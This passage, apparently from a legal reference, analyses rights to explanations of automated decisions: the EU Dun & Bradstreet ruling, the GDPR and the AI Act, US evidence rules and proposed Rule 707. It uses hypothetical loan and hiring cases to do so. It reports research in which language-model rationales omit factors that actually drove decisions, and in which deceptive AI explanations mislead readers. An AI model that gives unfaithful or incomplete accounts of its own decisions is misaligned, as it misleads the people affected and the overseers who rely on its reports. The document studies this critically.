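Services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health already use language models to draft patients' appeals. An appeal letter is an argument, so it doesn't have to be a faithful account of anybody's reasoning, but mistakes in it can hurt the patient's case. Courts reviewing ERISA denials normally look only at the record from the insurer's own process. If a model-drafted appeal describes a therapy session that never happened or leaves out a test result, the patient may not be able to correct the record later.

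### The insurers' account and the patients' reply

UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a planning aid. If the tool predicts that a patient will go home in two weeks, a care coordinator can arrange a ramp or home nursing in time. Coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care, but only a medical director may refuse it, by applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient. UnitedHealth says medical directors do not rely on nH Predict when they refuse care. The company had about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors in early 2026.

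In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna argues that PxDx speeds up approvals and identifies claims its policies don't cover. It says its doctors can work quickly because the policies already contain the medical research, and that they will overturn a denial if the patient supplies better information on appeal. Cigna also disputes the 1.2-second figure. Its argument for quick review has some force when two codes simply don't match, because looking at them for longer would add nothing. The argument is weaker if the patient's file would have shown that the treating doctor's office entered the wrong code.

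The patients suing in Lokken say in the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that they would not have paid the same premiums had they known that nH Predict would replace the promised review. On that theory, they can claim damages without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong.

They also dispute that the estimates were only for planning. Potter cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review a patient's need for care. An estimate of a short stay could therefore send a patient's file to a medical director on day 17 instead of day 25. The director could then refuse further care for honest clinical reasons without seeing the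 estimate, and the estimate wouldn't appear in the written explanation.

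## The European right to an explanation of an automated decision

In the European Union, a person can ask a company directly how an automated system used their data to reach a decision about them, and the company normally has a month to answer. The patients suing UnitedHealth, by contrast, needed a court order to get documents on how nH Predict works. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that the answer must describe what the company actually did. A fluent rationale that omits what influenced the decision doesn't meet that standard, although the person who receives it may have no way of knowing that anything is missing.

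The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15 lets people obtain the data an organisation holds about them and, for certain automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this created a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey that discusses the 2025 ruling, concludes that the EU right "now has content".

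### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet (D&B), which sells credit assessments, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. D&B went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

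Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) gave a woman a score and explained that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that she couldn't tell from this explanation how D&B had arrived at the score. D&B sent nothing more, yet the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted D&B to hand over the data it had used about CK, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. D&B would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check all this.

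D&B sent CK a score that showed very good credit, but the phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that D&B's information was false and wanted it checked. In 2022 it asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

### "Actually applied"

The CJEU started with the word "meaningful", which differs between the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch version means something like "useful", the Romanian "relevant" and the Spanish "significant", and the Court decided that the information must be all three. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that mean "procedure" and "principles". The Court adopted both meanings and held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the specific result.

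People subject to automated decisions can generally express their view and contest the outcome, and the Court reasoned that they can't do this properly without understanding why the decision was made.

A company therefore can't just send a complex formula, which most people couldn't use, or a detailed account of every step, which is neither concise nor easy to understand. On this view, the formula on the Vienna expert's list would not have been enough by itself.

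An explanation can also be too generic. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and "we consider your financial circumstances" doesn't tell them. The company must explain this even if the system is complex. The Court suggested that a company might explain how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what this reference calls recourse.

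Some earlier rulings required less. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only the overall weights of the factors across all cases. Such weights can mislead, because a model might give income half the total weight even though a poor credit history decided the case in question. Overall weights alone seem unlikely to satisfy the 2025 standard, since the explanation has to concern a specific result.

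The CJEU also dealt with the conflict between CK's good score and the phone company's decision to refuse her. If that decision rested on a different profile, she was entitled to see that profile, and D&B had to explain how it had produced the different result.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the explanation must contain enough for CK to verify it herself, and the CJEU's answer includes no such requirement. Another part of Article 15 lets her check that the underlying data about her are correct. Beyond that, the explanation must be true, but she may not get the information she needs to test it.

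A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. An Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that this was incompatible with the GDPR because national law can't fix the result of the weighing in advance.

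### When a score counts as a decision

This right applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee click "confirm". The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) makes that harder. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court then had to decide whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal.

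Suppose Walter Briggs lives in Vienna and applied to a lender there. The language model and the loan officer belong to the same company, whereas SCHUFA and OQ's lender were separate companies, but the reasoning in that case probably still applies. The officer spent twelve seconds on the file, and the lender copied the model's sentence about debt into its letter. That sentence is evidence that the lender relied heavily on the model, so it helps Briggs establish his right to an explanation, whether or not it is a good explanation.

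### Testing the debt sentence

Briggs asks the lender for the logic involved, and the lender sends him the model's full rationale, which is two sentences about debt. The rationale is concise and easy to understand, so it passes the part of the test that a formula would fail.

The model processed Briggs's address, his employer and a year of bank transactions, but the rationale mentions only debts and income. Briggs can discover this without a technical expert by requesting a copy of his data and comparing it with the rationale. The comparison shows that the lender hasn't told him which of his data the system used, though it doesn't prove that his address affected the decision.

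The rationale also leaves out the procedure. Briggs can't learn from it that a language model returned "decline" or that an officer confirmed the result almost at once. A lender could add both facts from its own records without querying the model.

The principles are harder to explain. If the rationale doesn't mention the applicant's address but the model would have approved the same file with a different one, the explanation fails because it omits a principle the model applied. A lender that has never tested its model can't know whether its explanations have this flaw. It could truthfully write, "A language model assessed your application, and we don't know which facts decided it," but that would still fall short, because the model's complexity doesn't relieve the lender of its duty to explain. In practice, a lender that uses a language model to decide applications has to investigate how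 the model treats them or risk sending untrue explanations.

Briggs can test the rationale by asking what would have changed the result. Suppose the lender says it would have approved a debt ratio of 40 percent or less. He would have to cut his monthly payments by 92, from 1,932 to 1,840. If he does so and the lender refuses him again, its reply was probably wrong or incomplete, as with the public-housing family that got rid of its savings but still owned a home. The second refusal might also have an innocent cause, such as a missed bill in the meantime or random variation in the model's answers.

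Complaining to the data protection authority would cost less than paying off debts to see whether the decision changes. The authority can require a company to provide any information the authority needs for its work, and it could ask what the model decides when only the address in the file is changed. The CJEU didn't say that an authority must run such a test, so whether it happens depends largely on the authority's interest and staffing.

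Briggs might also want text that the lender never sent him, such as a saved chain of thought. His right to demand it depends on whether it is personal data. In Nowak (2017), the CJEU held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. In YS (2014), however, it held that the legal analysis in an internal note about a residence application was not personal data, although the facts about the applicant in that analysis were. The lender would rely on YS. Briggs seems to have the better argument, because a text that weighs his debts against his income assesses him, as an examiner's comments assess a candidate, and doesn't interpret the law.

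### Would the AI Act's logs contain the rationale?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, took effect in stages from 2024. Its Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, including creditworthiness assessment and hiring. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 19 puts a similar duty on the systems' providers. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires, possibly for longer than six months.

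Article 12 doesn't mention rationales. It requires logs that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation, but it leaves their exact contents open except for remote biometric identification. A log that recorded the time, the model version, the file number and "decline" might well be enough, because the drafters were mainly concerned with the safety of the system, not with proof in an individual dispute. One could argue that the log must also include the text a language model produces when it refuses a loan, because nobody can supervise the model without seeing that text.

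The duty to keep a log is broader than the duty to create one. If the lender's system automatically logs the two sentences about debt, Article 26 appears to require the lender to keep them with the rest of the log. The lender can probably avoid this by configuring the system not to log the text. The six-month retention period is also short compared with the 25 months that a US lender must keep a consumer's file, and the GDPR discourages companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

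These logging duties do not yet apply to lenders or employers. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The amendment came into force on July 27, 2026.

### Article 86 and the new credit rules

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated. The affected person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision.

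This could help Carol Dunning, the dispatcher, if she had applied in the EU. Even if her recruiter had done enough of the work that the GDPR right did not apply, the employer would have to explain what role the software played in the rejection. "Limited recent experience with routing software" is a reason for the rejection, but it does not explain that role.

The amendment postpones only three sections of the Act, and Article 86 isn't in any of them. The law firm Steptoe notes that obligations the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates, which would mean Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026.

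A company still has two arguments against applying Article 86 now. It could claim that no system is legally high-risk yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Dunning would reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The second, stronger argument relies on the amended Article 111. If a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to its operator only if someone significantly changes the system's design afterwards. Read literally, this exempts almost every hiring tool now in use from Article 86, possibly for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

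Loan applicants may have to rely on the revised Consumer Credit Directive instead of Article 86, which applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski argues that the directive already provides it for credit. Under the directive, consumers can ask for an explanation whenever a credit check involves automated processing of their data. They can also request human intervention, according to a European Parliament summary. Member states had to apply their national versions from November 20, 2026, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Briggs could use these rules only if he wanted the van for private use, because they protect consumers and not businesses.

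| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How automated the decision must be | Solely automated, including a score that someone draws strongly on | Automated processing involved in the credit check | Based on a high-risk system's output |
| What the company must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The logic and risks, and their significance and effects on the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
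| Starting date | May 2018 | November 20, 2026 | August 2, 2026, subject to the arguments above |

### Do explanation tools help the person affected?

Some scholars doubt that explanation tools can deliver what these laws promise. *Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) notes that the law asks people for reasons partly to make them think harder about their decisions, as with US credit notices. An explanation that a tool generates after a prediction has no such effect. A chain of thought can influence the answer, but the model doesn't risk embarrassment if its reasons are poor.

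Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also think explanation tools are of little use to someone who wants to contest a decision. The tools give clues that an expert has to investigate, and most people can't read the tools' charts. The tools are good at making people trust the system, which worries the researchers because a language model can make even a wrong answer sound reasonable. They want regulators to examine the systems and their data directly.

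Górski shares much of this scepticism. In earlier experiments, lawyers who saw passages that a tool had highlighted as important were unsure how to interpret them. He wants companies to justify their decisions instead, by setting out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the result. He compares this to a court judgment, in which a judge is not expected to describe the brain activity behind the decision. He thinks language models could draft these justifications, with a layer of fixed rules to guard against invented statements.

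A justification of this kind would be useful to Briggs because, if it gave his income as 4,600, he would see that the lender had missed his weekend earnings. But it would be evidence of whether the decision was sound rather than what caused it. The 2025 standard concerns what the company actually applied, so a justification can accompany the explanation but can't replace it.

In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, Douglas (2025) concludes that post-hoc explanations are too unreliable to use for identifying or overturning unfair decisions. He would allow full automation only with interpretable models, much as Rudin proposed for high-stakes decisions. He would not automate predictions about human behaviour, such as loan defaults.

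In *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, Grozdanovski argues that litigants can't have a fair trial without post-hoc explanations, because a claimant who doesn't know why a system produced a harmful result can't argue about its cause or answer the company's account on equal terms. He criticises two EU liability laws, then still proposals, for helping claimants find out whether a company followed technical standards but not why its system went wrong. The European Commission dropped one of them in 2025. The other, on defective products, covers harms such as injury and property damage, so it wouldn't help someone who lost a loan or a job.

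Grozdanovski is right that a claimant needs something to argue against. Briggs couldn't have questioned the sentence about debt if the lender had given no reason, and a specific false statement is easier to challenge than silence. The sceptics object to treating the company's explanation as proof. Letting an authority or a court inspect the disputed material answers part of that objection, but only for people who get as far as a complaint.

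### Burden of proof and US discovery

A US claimant can usually get more of the underlying evidence than a European one. In discovery, Briggs could demand his file, the prompt, the logs and the lender's internal tests. Most EU countries have no equivalent of discovery. Each side mainly presents its own evidence and asks the judge to order disclosure of particular documents, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know which documents exist. Under the GDPR, Briggs can obtain his data and an explanation without suing, normally free of charge, but he isn't entitled to the lender's tests or to its results for other applicants.

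EU discrimination law makes up for some of this by shifting the burden of proof. In a US claim of intentional discrimination, that burden stays with Briggs. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive, once he establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the lender must prove that there was none. The directive also covers neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification, so Briggs wouldn't have to show that anyone intentionally used his address as a proxy for race.

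The CJEU applied these rules to a neighbourhood in CHEZ (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted the meters in a mostly Roma district six or seven metres above the ground, out of the residents' reach. The Court held that a practice directed at a whole district could amount to ethnic discrimination.

Secrecy can also count against a defendant. In Danfoss (1989), the Court held that an employer whose pay system nobody could understand had to prove that it didn't discriminate, once female employees had shown that they earned less than men on average. In Meister (2012), it held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that refusing to disclose anything could help establish a presumption of discrimination. An explanation that a company can't reconcile with its own data could plausibly help establish that presumption too, though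 the CJEU didn't decide this in CK's case.

Equality bodies may eventually get better evidence than individuals can. The amended AI Act lets public bodies that enforce the right to non-discrimination obtain documents created or kept under the Act. They do this through the national regulator, which can request the documents from the lender. There may be few logs to request until the logging duties start in December 2027.

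If the successful application from Briggs's workmate across the river were enough to shift the burden of proof, the lender would have to prove that neither Briggs's ethnicity nor an unjustified use of his address led to the refusal. The two sentences about debt couldn't prove that. Briggs might also have to wait a long time, as CK did. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling that D&B had broken the law and the CJEU's judgment on what it had to tell her.

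## Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707: when a court should admit machine output

No federal rule of evidence specifically covers AI output. Under proposed Rule 707, a party offering such output without an expert witness would have to prove that it is reliable. The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025 but had not adopted it by early December 2026. A US trial of Briggs's claims would therefore follow the existing rules, which make it fairly easy for him to use the sentence about debt against the lender, but harder for the lender to use it to prove why the model refused him.

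### The gap the rule would fill

Under Rule 702, a party that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury and the opinion rests on enough facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Lawyers call this the Daubert test, after a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong.

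The test covers AI when an expert relies on it. It doesn't clearly apply when a party submits a printout, or calls a witness who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. Jesse Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the drafting committee, gives the facial recognition example in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

The published text of Rule 707 would have applied the four requirements to any machine-generated evidence that a party offered without an expert, if the same content would count as expert testimony from a person. It exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

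The committee rewrote the rule after receiving public comments. The May 2026 draft covers only artificial intelligence, which it defines broadly as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. The party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced it reliably. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

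A note to the draft suggests that judges consider factors including which records the system keeps or deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result. An expert could overcome that by describing the system's training and citing validation studies that show a low error rate.

### More than 70 comments and no rule

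In a memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, defends the rule on grounds of consistency. Courts already exclude experts who can't explain the AI behind their opinions. In Jackson v. Nuvasive, a federal court in Delaware rejected a damages expert's use of a patent-scoring tool because he couldn't explain how it calculated its scores. Capra thinks it would make no sense to let a party escape that scrutiny by presenting the tool's output without an expert.

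The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, reasoning that AI output often functions like expert testimony. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Other commenters saw no problem yet and wanted the committee to wait.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, supported the rule's goal but urged the committee to reject the text. It argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence, and that "machine-generated" covered a lot of technology that isn't AI. The first objection has some merit, because parties can read a rule for admitting AI output without an expert as permission not to call one. The revised draft largely addresses this objection by normally requiring an expert.

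Some critics objected to applying the test for expert witnesses to machine output. According to testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) packet for its January hearing, readers would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit models and algorithms. Capra answers that if the committee wrote separate standards for machines, the same AI system would face one test if an expert testified about it and a different one if nobody did.

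The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the original draft of Rule 707. In May 2026 its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, criticised a companion draft on deepfakes, and her arguments also apply to Rule 707. She said courts had dealt with edited photographs for years under the existing rules. She also predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants from giving notice, because defendants don't want to reveal their trial strategy. Her point about notice matters less in a civil case like Briggs's, where the parties exchange most of their evidence before trial.

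On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised draft yet. It wanted technology specialists and lawyers to examine the text at its autumn meeting, which PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) lists for October 15. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, suggested in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* that the committee also consider whether anyone can properly test admitted AI evidence in front of a jury if there is no expert to cross-examine.

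Work on Rule 707 seems to be losing momentum. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it, amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. The revised draft would need another round of public comment. If the judiciary published it in August 2027, the rule would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest under the usual timetable.

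### Briggs offers the sentence against the lender

Suppose Briggs wants the jury to see the sentence about debt so that he can prove what the lender told him and then challenge it. The sentence is relevant because the lender's stated reason matters to both his discrimination claim and his complaint about the notice.

Next he must authenticate the sentence under Rule 901, which means offering enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what he says it is. The letter is easy to authenticate because the lender sent it. For the model's original output, he can point out that the lender produced the log in discovery, which federal courts commonly accept as a sign that a document is genuine.

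Briggs can also use Rule 901(b)(9), which lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system by describing that process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". What has to be accurate depends on what the party is trying to prove. Briggs only wants to prove which words the model generated, so he has to show that the logging software recorded them correctly, but not that they are true.

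The standard under Rule 901(b)(9) is low. In United States v. Gafford (2025), a woman had put an Apple AirTag in an envelope and tracked it to the home of a man accused of embezzling mail. She couldn't explain how the device worked, but she had tested it once by mailing it to her brother. A federal appeals court held that this was enough. In United States v. Gogic (2025), by contrast, a judge ruled that spreadsheets of intercepted messages could not be admitted with a certificate that showed little more than that someone had copied the files. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* studies six years of federal opinions on the rule, after the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried called for abolishing it.

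Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. The hearsay rule shouldn't stop Briggs, who isn't offering the sentence as true. Rule 801 also defines a statement as an assertion by a person, so machine output usually isn't hearsay, whatever a party offers it to prove. In United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado (2015), the Ninth Circuit considered a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates of an arrest near the Mexican border. The program had placed the marker automatically, so no person had asserted anything. If somebody had placed and labelled the marker by hand, it would have been hearsay.

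How that distinction applies to language models is unsettled. A model that writes "debt-to-income ratio too high" after processing an application resembles the automatic marker. But if the lender's compliance manager had written in the prompt, "If the ratio is above 40, give debt as the reason," the model's output would look more like the manager's own assertion.

If a court did treat it as a human statement, Briggs could turn to Rule 801(d)(2), which lets a party introduce an opponent's own statements. The rule covers statements that the opponent made, authorised or adopted, and those that its employees and agents made about matters within their jobs. The letter plainly qualifies. The model's other sentence, about limited capacity for further borrowing, never reached Briggs. He would have to argue that the lender adopted it when the officer clicked "confirm", although the click may show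 only that the officer accepted the outcome. He probably couldn't call the model an agent, because US agency law generally treats software as a tool. (The ruling that Workday could be the employers' agent concerned the company, not its program.)

Courts don't require an opponent's statement to be trustworthy or to rest on first-hand knowledge. The lender therefore couldn't keep its own letter out by proving that its model's explanations are unreliable. It's unclear whether Rule 707 would change this, since the draft has no exception for an opponent's AI output. The rule shouldn't apply as long as Briggs is proving only what the lender told him, because that isn't expert opinion. The grantees who used ChatGPT's reasons against the government were mostly in the same position.

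A plaintiff who offers a rationale as proof of why the model decided as it did has a harder task. If the model had written "applicant lives in a high-risk area", Briggs would want the jury to believe that this was the reason. The rules would still let him introduce the rationale, but its weight as proof would depend on whether it faithfully described how the model reached its decision.

### The lender offers the same sentence in its defence

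The lender can use the sentence to explain what its loan officer did. If the officer testifies that they read it and clicked "confirm" because of it, the jury can consider its effect on the officer without assuming that it is true. This supports the lender's claim that no employee meant to discriminate.

Briggs has to show only that the model generated the sentence and that the lender sent it. To prove that the model refused Briggs because of his debts, the lender also has to show that the sentence correctly identifies what caused the refusal. To defeat the discrimination claim, it must convince the jury that nothing missing from the sentence, such as the address, changed the result.

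The sentence does little to show that debt caused the refusal. Suppose the model cites debt in 95 of every 100 refusals caused by debt. Suppose it also cites debt in 90 of every 100 refusals caused by an address when the applicant's debt ratio was over the limit too. A juror who thought the two causes equally likely before reading the sentence should then put the chance that it was debt at 95 in 185, or about 51 percent.

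The existing rules don't handle the lender's use of the letter well. The letter is the lender's own out-of-court statement, and Rule 801(d)(2) admits such a statement only against the party that made it. The lender might try the business records exception, but that exception requires information from someone with knowledge, and nobody at the lender knows why the model refused. A judge can also reject a business record whose source or method looks untrustworthy. In Palmer v. Hoffman (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as a routine record because the railway had prepared it mainly for litigation. A rationale that the lender's lawyers requested after Briggs complained would face the same objection.

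If machine output isn't hearsay, the hearsay rule doesn't exclude the model's log, even though the log contains the same words as the letter. The authentication requirement may not keep it out either, because a court could find that the log accurately records the model's text and leave the truth of that text to the jury. The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin worries about this gap. According to his abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

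Briggs could reasonably object to the log under the current rules. Why a language model refused a loan is a technical question, and Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that require technical knowledge. The loan officer therefore couldn't tell the jury that the model refused Briggs because of his debts. Letting the log prove the same thing without a witness would defeat the rule's purpose. But this argument might fail because Rule 701 governs only witnesses. The revised Rule 707 would resolve this by requiring the lender to bring an expert in nearly every case.

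### What a fluent reason does to its reader

Briggs could also ask the judge to exclude the log under Rule 403 because it is likely to mislead the jury. Experiments on AI explanations support this argument.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) recruited 80 online workers to judge whether factual claims were true. Some had no help, and others read ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. The explanations raised overall accuracy from about 59 percent to 74 percent. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it were right only 35 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for people who judged the same kind of claim without help.

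Danry and colleagues (2025) tested whether an explanation makes a wrong verdict more persuasive. They collected 23,840 judgements from 1,192 people, partly about news headlines. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and they increased belief in false headlines more than wrongly labelling the headlines true without an explanation. Explanations with invalid logic were less convincing, but this does little to help Briggs, because refusing a loan over a high debt ratio is not illogical.

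In maze-solving experiments with 731 people, however, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations could reduce reliance on wrong AI answers when they made the answers easier to check. Jurors can check part of the sentence about debt by working out the ratio, but they may then wrongly feel that they have verified the whole explanation.

None of these people were jurors, and none had heard an opposing expert or a judge's instructions. A judge might reasonably decide that cross-examination and a warning would be enough. The note to Rule 707 suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. Briggs would need the judge to give jurors a more specific warning that a true statement about his debts may not be the reason the model refused him.

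### The four requirements applied to the sentence about debt

If the lender had to satisfy Rule 702's requirements, it could probably meet the one about helping the jury. The jurors have to decide why the model refused Briggs, and they can't work that out from ordinary experience.

Whether the model's explanation rests on sufficient facts or data is more doubtful. The application may contain enough information for a lending decision, but explaining that decision requires information about what the model did with the application. If the model wrote the explanation after its answer, the lender would have to show that the explanation drew on whatever produced the answer, not just on the application and the word "decline". Feature attribution comes closer to meeting this requirement because it calculates its figures from the model's behaviour.

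The lender would have the most trouble showing that its method is reliable. Researchers have tested whether models' stated reasons match their decisions and have published error rates, which courts consider under the Daubert test. The results weaken the lender's case. When changing an applicant's religion changed one model's loan decision, the model cited religion only about an eighth of the time. A lender could test its own model and might get better results for some factors, but a court today would not accept a general claim that a model's rationales identify the causes of its decisions.

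The lender can't validate its model's explanation by showing that the model predicts defaults very accurately. Capra's memo quotes a law review article that borrows a comparison from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather trust an aircraft that has never flown but has a detailed explanation of its safety, or one that has completed 100 safe flights but has no explanation. Most people would choose the tested aircraft, which is a good argument for admitting well-tested AI output that nobody can fully explain. It doesn't help the lender, because the evidence here is the model's explanation, and a record of good predictions validates only the model's decisions.

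Another article in the memo, *Machines Like Me* (Jurs and DeVito, 2024), describes an image classifier that told huskies from wolves by detecting snow, which tended to appear in the husky pictures. Accuracy tests on similar pictures would have made the classifier look reliable. Jurs and DeVito want a court to accept an explanation only if the recipient can understand it, it has enough detail, and it reasonably represents what the system did. They call the last condition fidelity, another word for faithfulness. The sentence about debt is easy to understand, but Briggs disputes its fidelity.

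The lender could meet the requirement of reliable application to the case if it had records of the exact model, prompt and loan application. In Matter of Weber (2024), an expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft's Copilot but couldn't recall his prompt. The New York court tried a prompt several times and got a different figure each time. It also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and the response was that experts should always verify them.

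An expert who had experimented with the lender's model might be able to testify that Briggs's debt ratio contributed to the refusal. That testimony could satisfy all four requirements, but the proof would come from the experiments, and the model's own rationale would add almost nothing.

### Testing a machine's credibility

The idea of testing machines somewhat as courts test witnesses comes largely from legal scholar Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017). Roth observed that courts had treated machine output as hearsay, as physical evidence or as a method behind an expert's opinion, and argued that none of these categories gave juries enough help in deciding whether to believe it. A machine can convey a claim that is false because of the machine's design, unclear, or based on faulty analysis. Roth proposed safeguards against these dangers, such as access to the machine before trial, disclosure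 of its earlier output, ways to impeach it in court, and sometimes a corroboration requirement.

Roth's *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* later extended the argument to other sources that nobody can usefully cross-examine, including animals and absent human speakers. The committee invited her to its discussions of Rule 707, and the revised note has something in common with her approach. The note suggests that a party might attack AI output by showing that the system has produced contradictory outputs.

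Briggs could use that method with the file of the workmate who got a loan. If the model described the workmate's slightly larger debts as manageable, Briggs could read both rationales to the jury. He would have to prove only that the model had treated similar debts as disqualifying in his file and acceptable in the workmate's, not what caused either decision.

This suits rationales better than a single ruling on reliability, because a model's rationales may be accurate about debt but omit any mention of race. Its weakness is the expense of obtaining the other files, finding the contradictions and paying an expert to explain them, which a roofer suing over an $18,000 loan may not be able to afford.

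Bellin would put less of the burden on the opponent. He proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that a party would need an exception to introduce them. The result would be sensible in Briggs's case, as long as courts also treated the model's text as the lender's own statement when Briggs offered it. Briggs could still use the sentence against the lender, while the lender would need an exception to use it in its own defence.

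The proposal has two difficulties. Furman reports the committee's view that hearsay law is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI process. The Haub Advocacy Blog adds that most hearsay exceptions assume a human speaker. One exception, for example, admits what people say under the stress of a startling event because they are thought to have had no time to invent anything, and this reasoning doesn't apply to a model. Bellin still considers the hearsay framework "surprisingly well-suited" to AI. For rationales, much would depend on the business records exception, and on whether a judge who knew the research on omitted factors would still consider a model's account of its own decision trustworthy.

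## What to keep, and how to test a rationale by re-running the decision

A court can learn more about why a model refused someone by re-running the model than by reading its rationale. In a re-run test, an examiner runs the model many times on the original file and on a copy with one fact changed, then compares how often it refuses each version. The test is possible only if the organisation kept the right records and somebody can still run the model. People disagree about whether to keep the rationale itself.

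### Arguments for keeping rationales

A rationale saved on the day of the decision shows which reason the organisation had before anyone complained. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) argues that decision-makers should write the record when they issue the decision, because a reader can't tell a later record from a rationalisation. Brandes accepts that a record written at the time can also be false, and that any check that reads only the record gives the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form. Like the timestamp on the refusal of Ortega's scan, the date on Briggs's rationale doesn't show what caused the decision.

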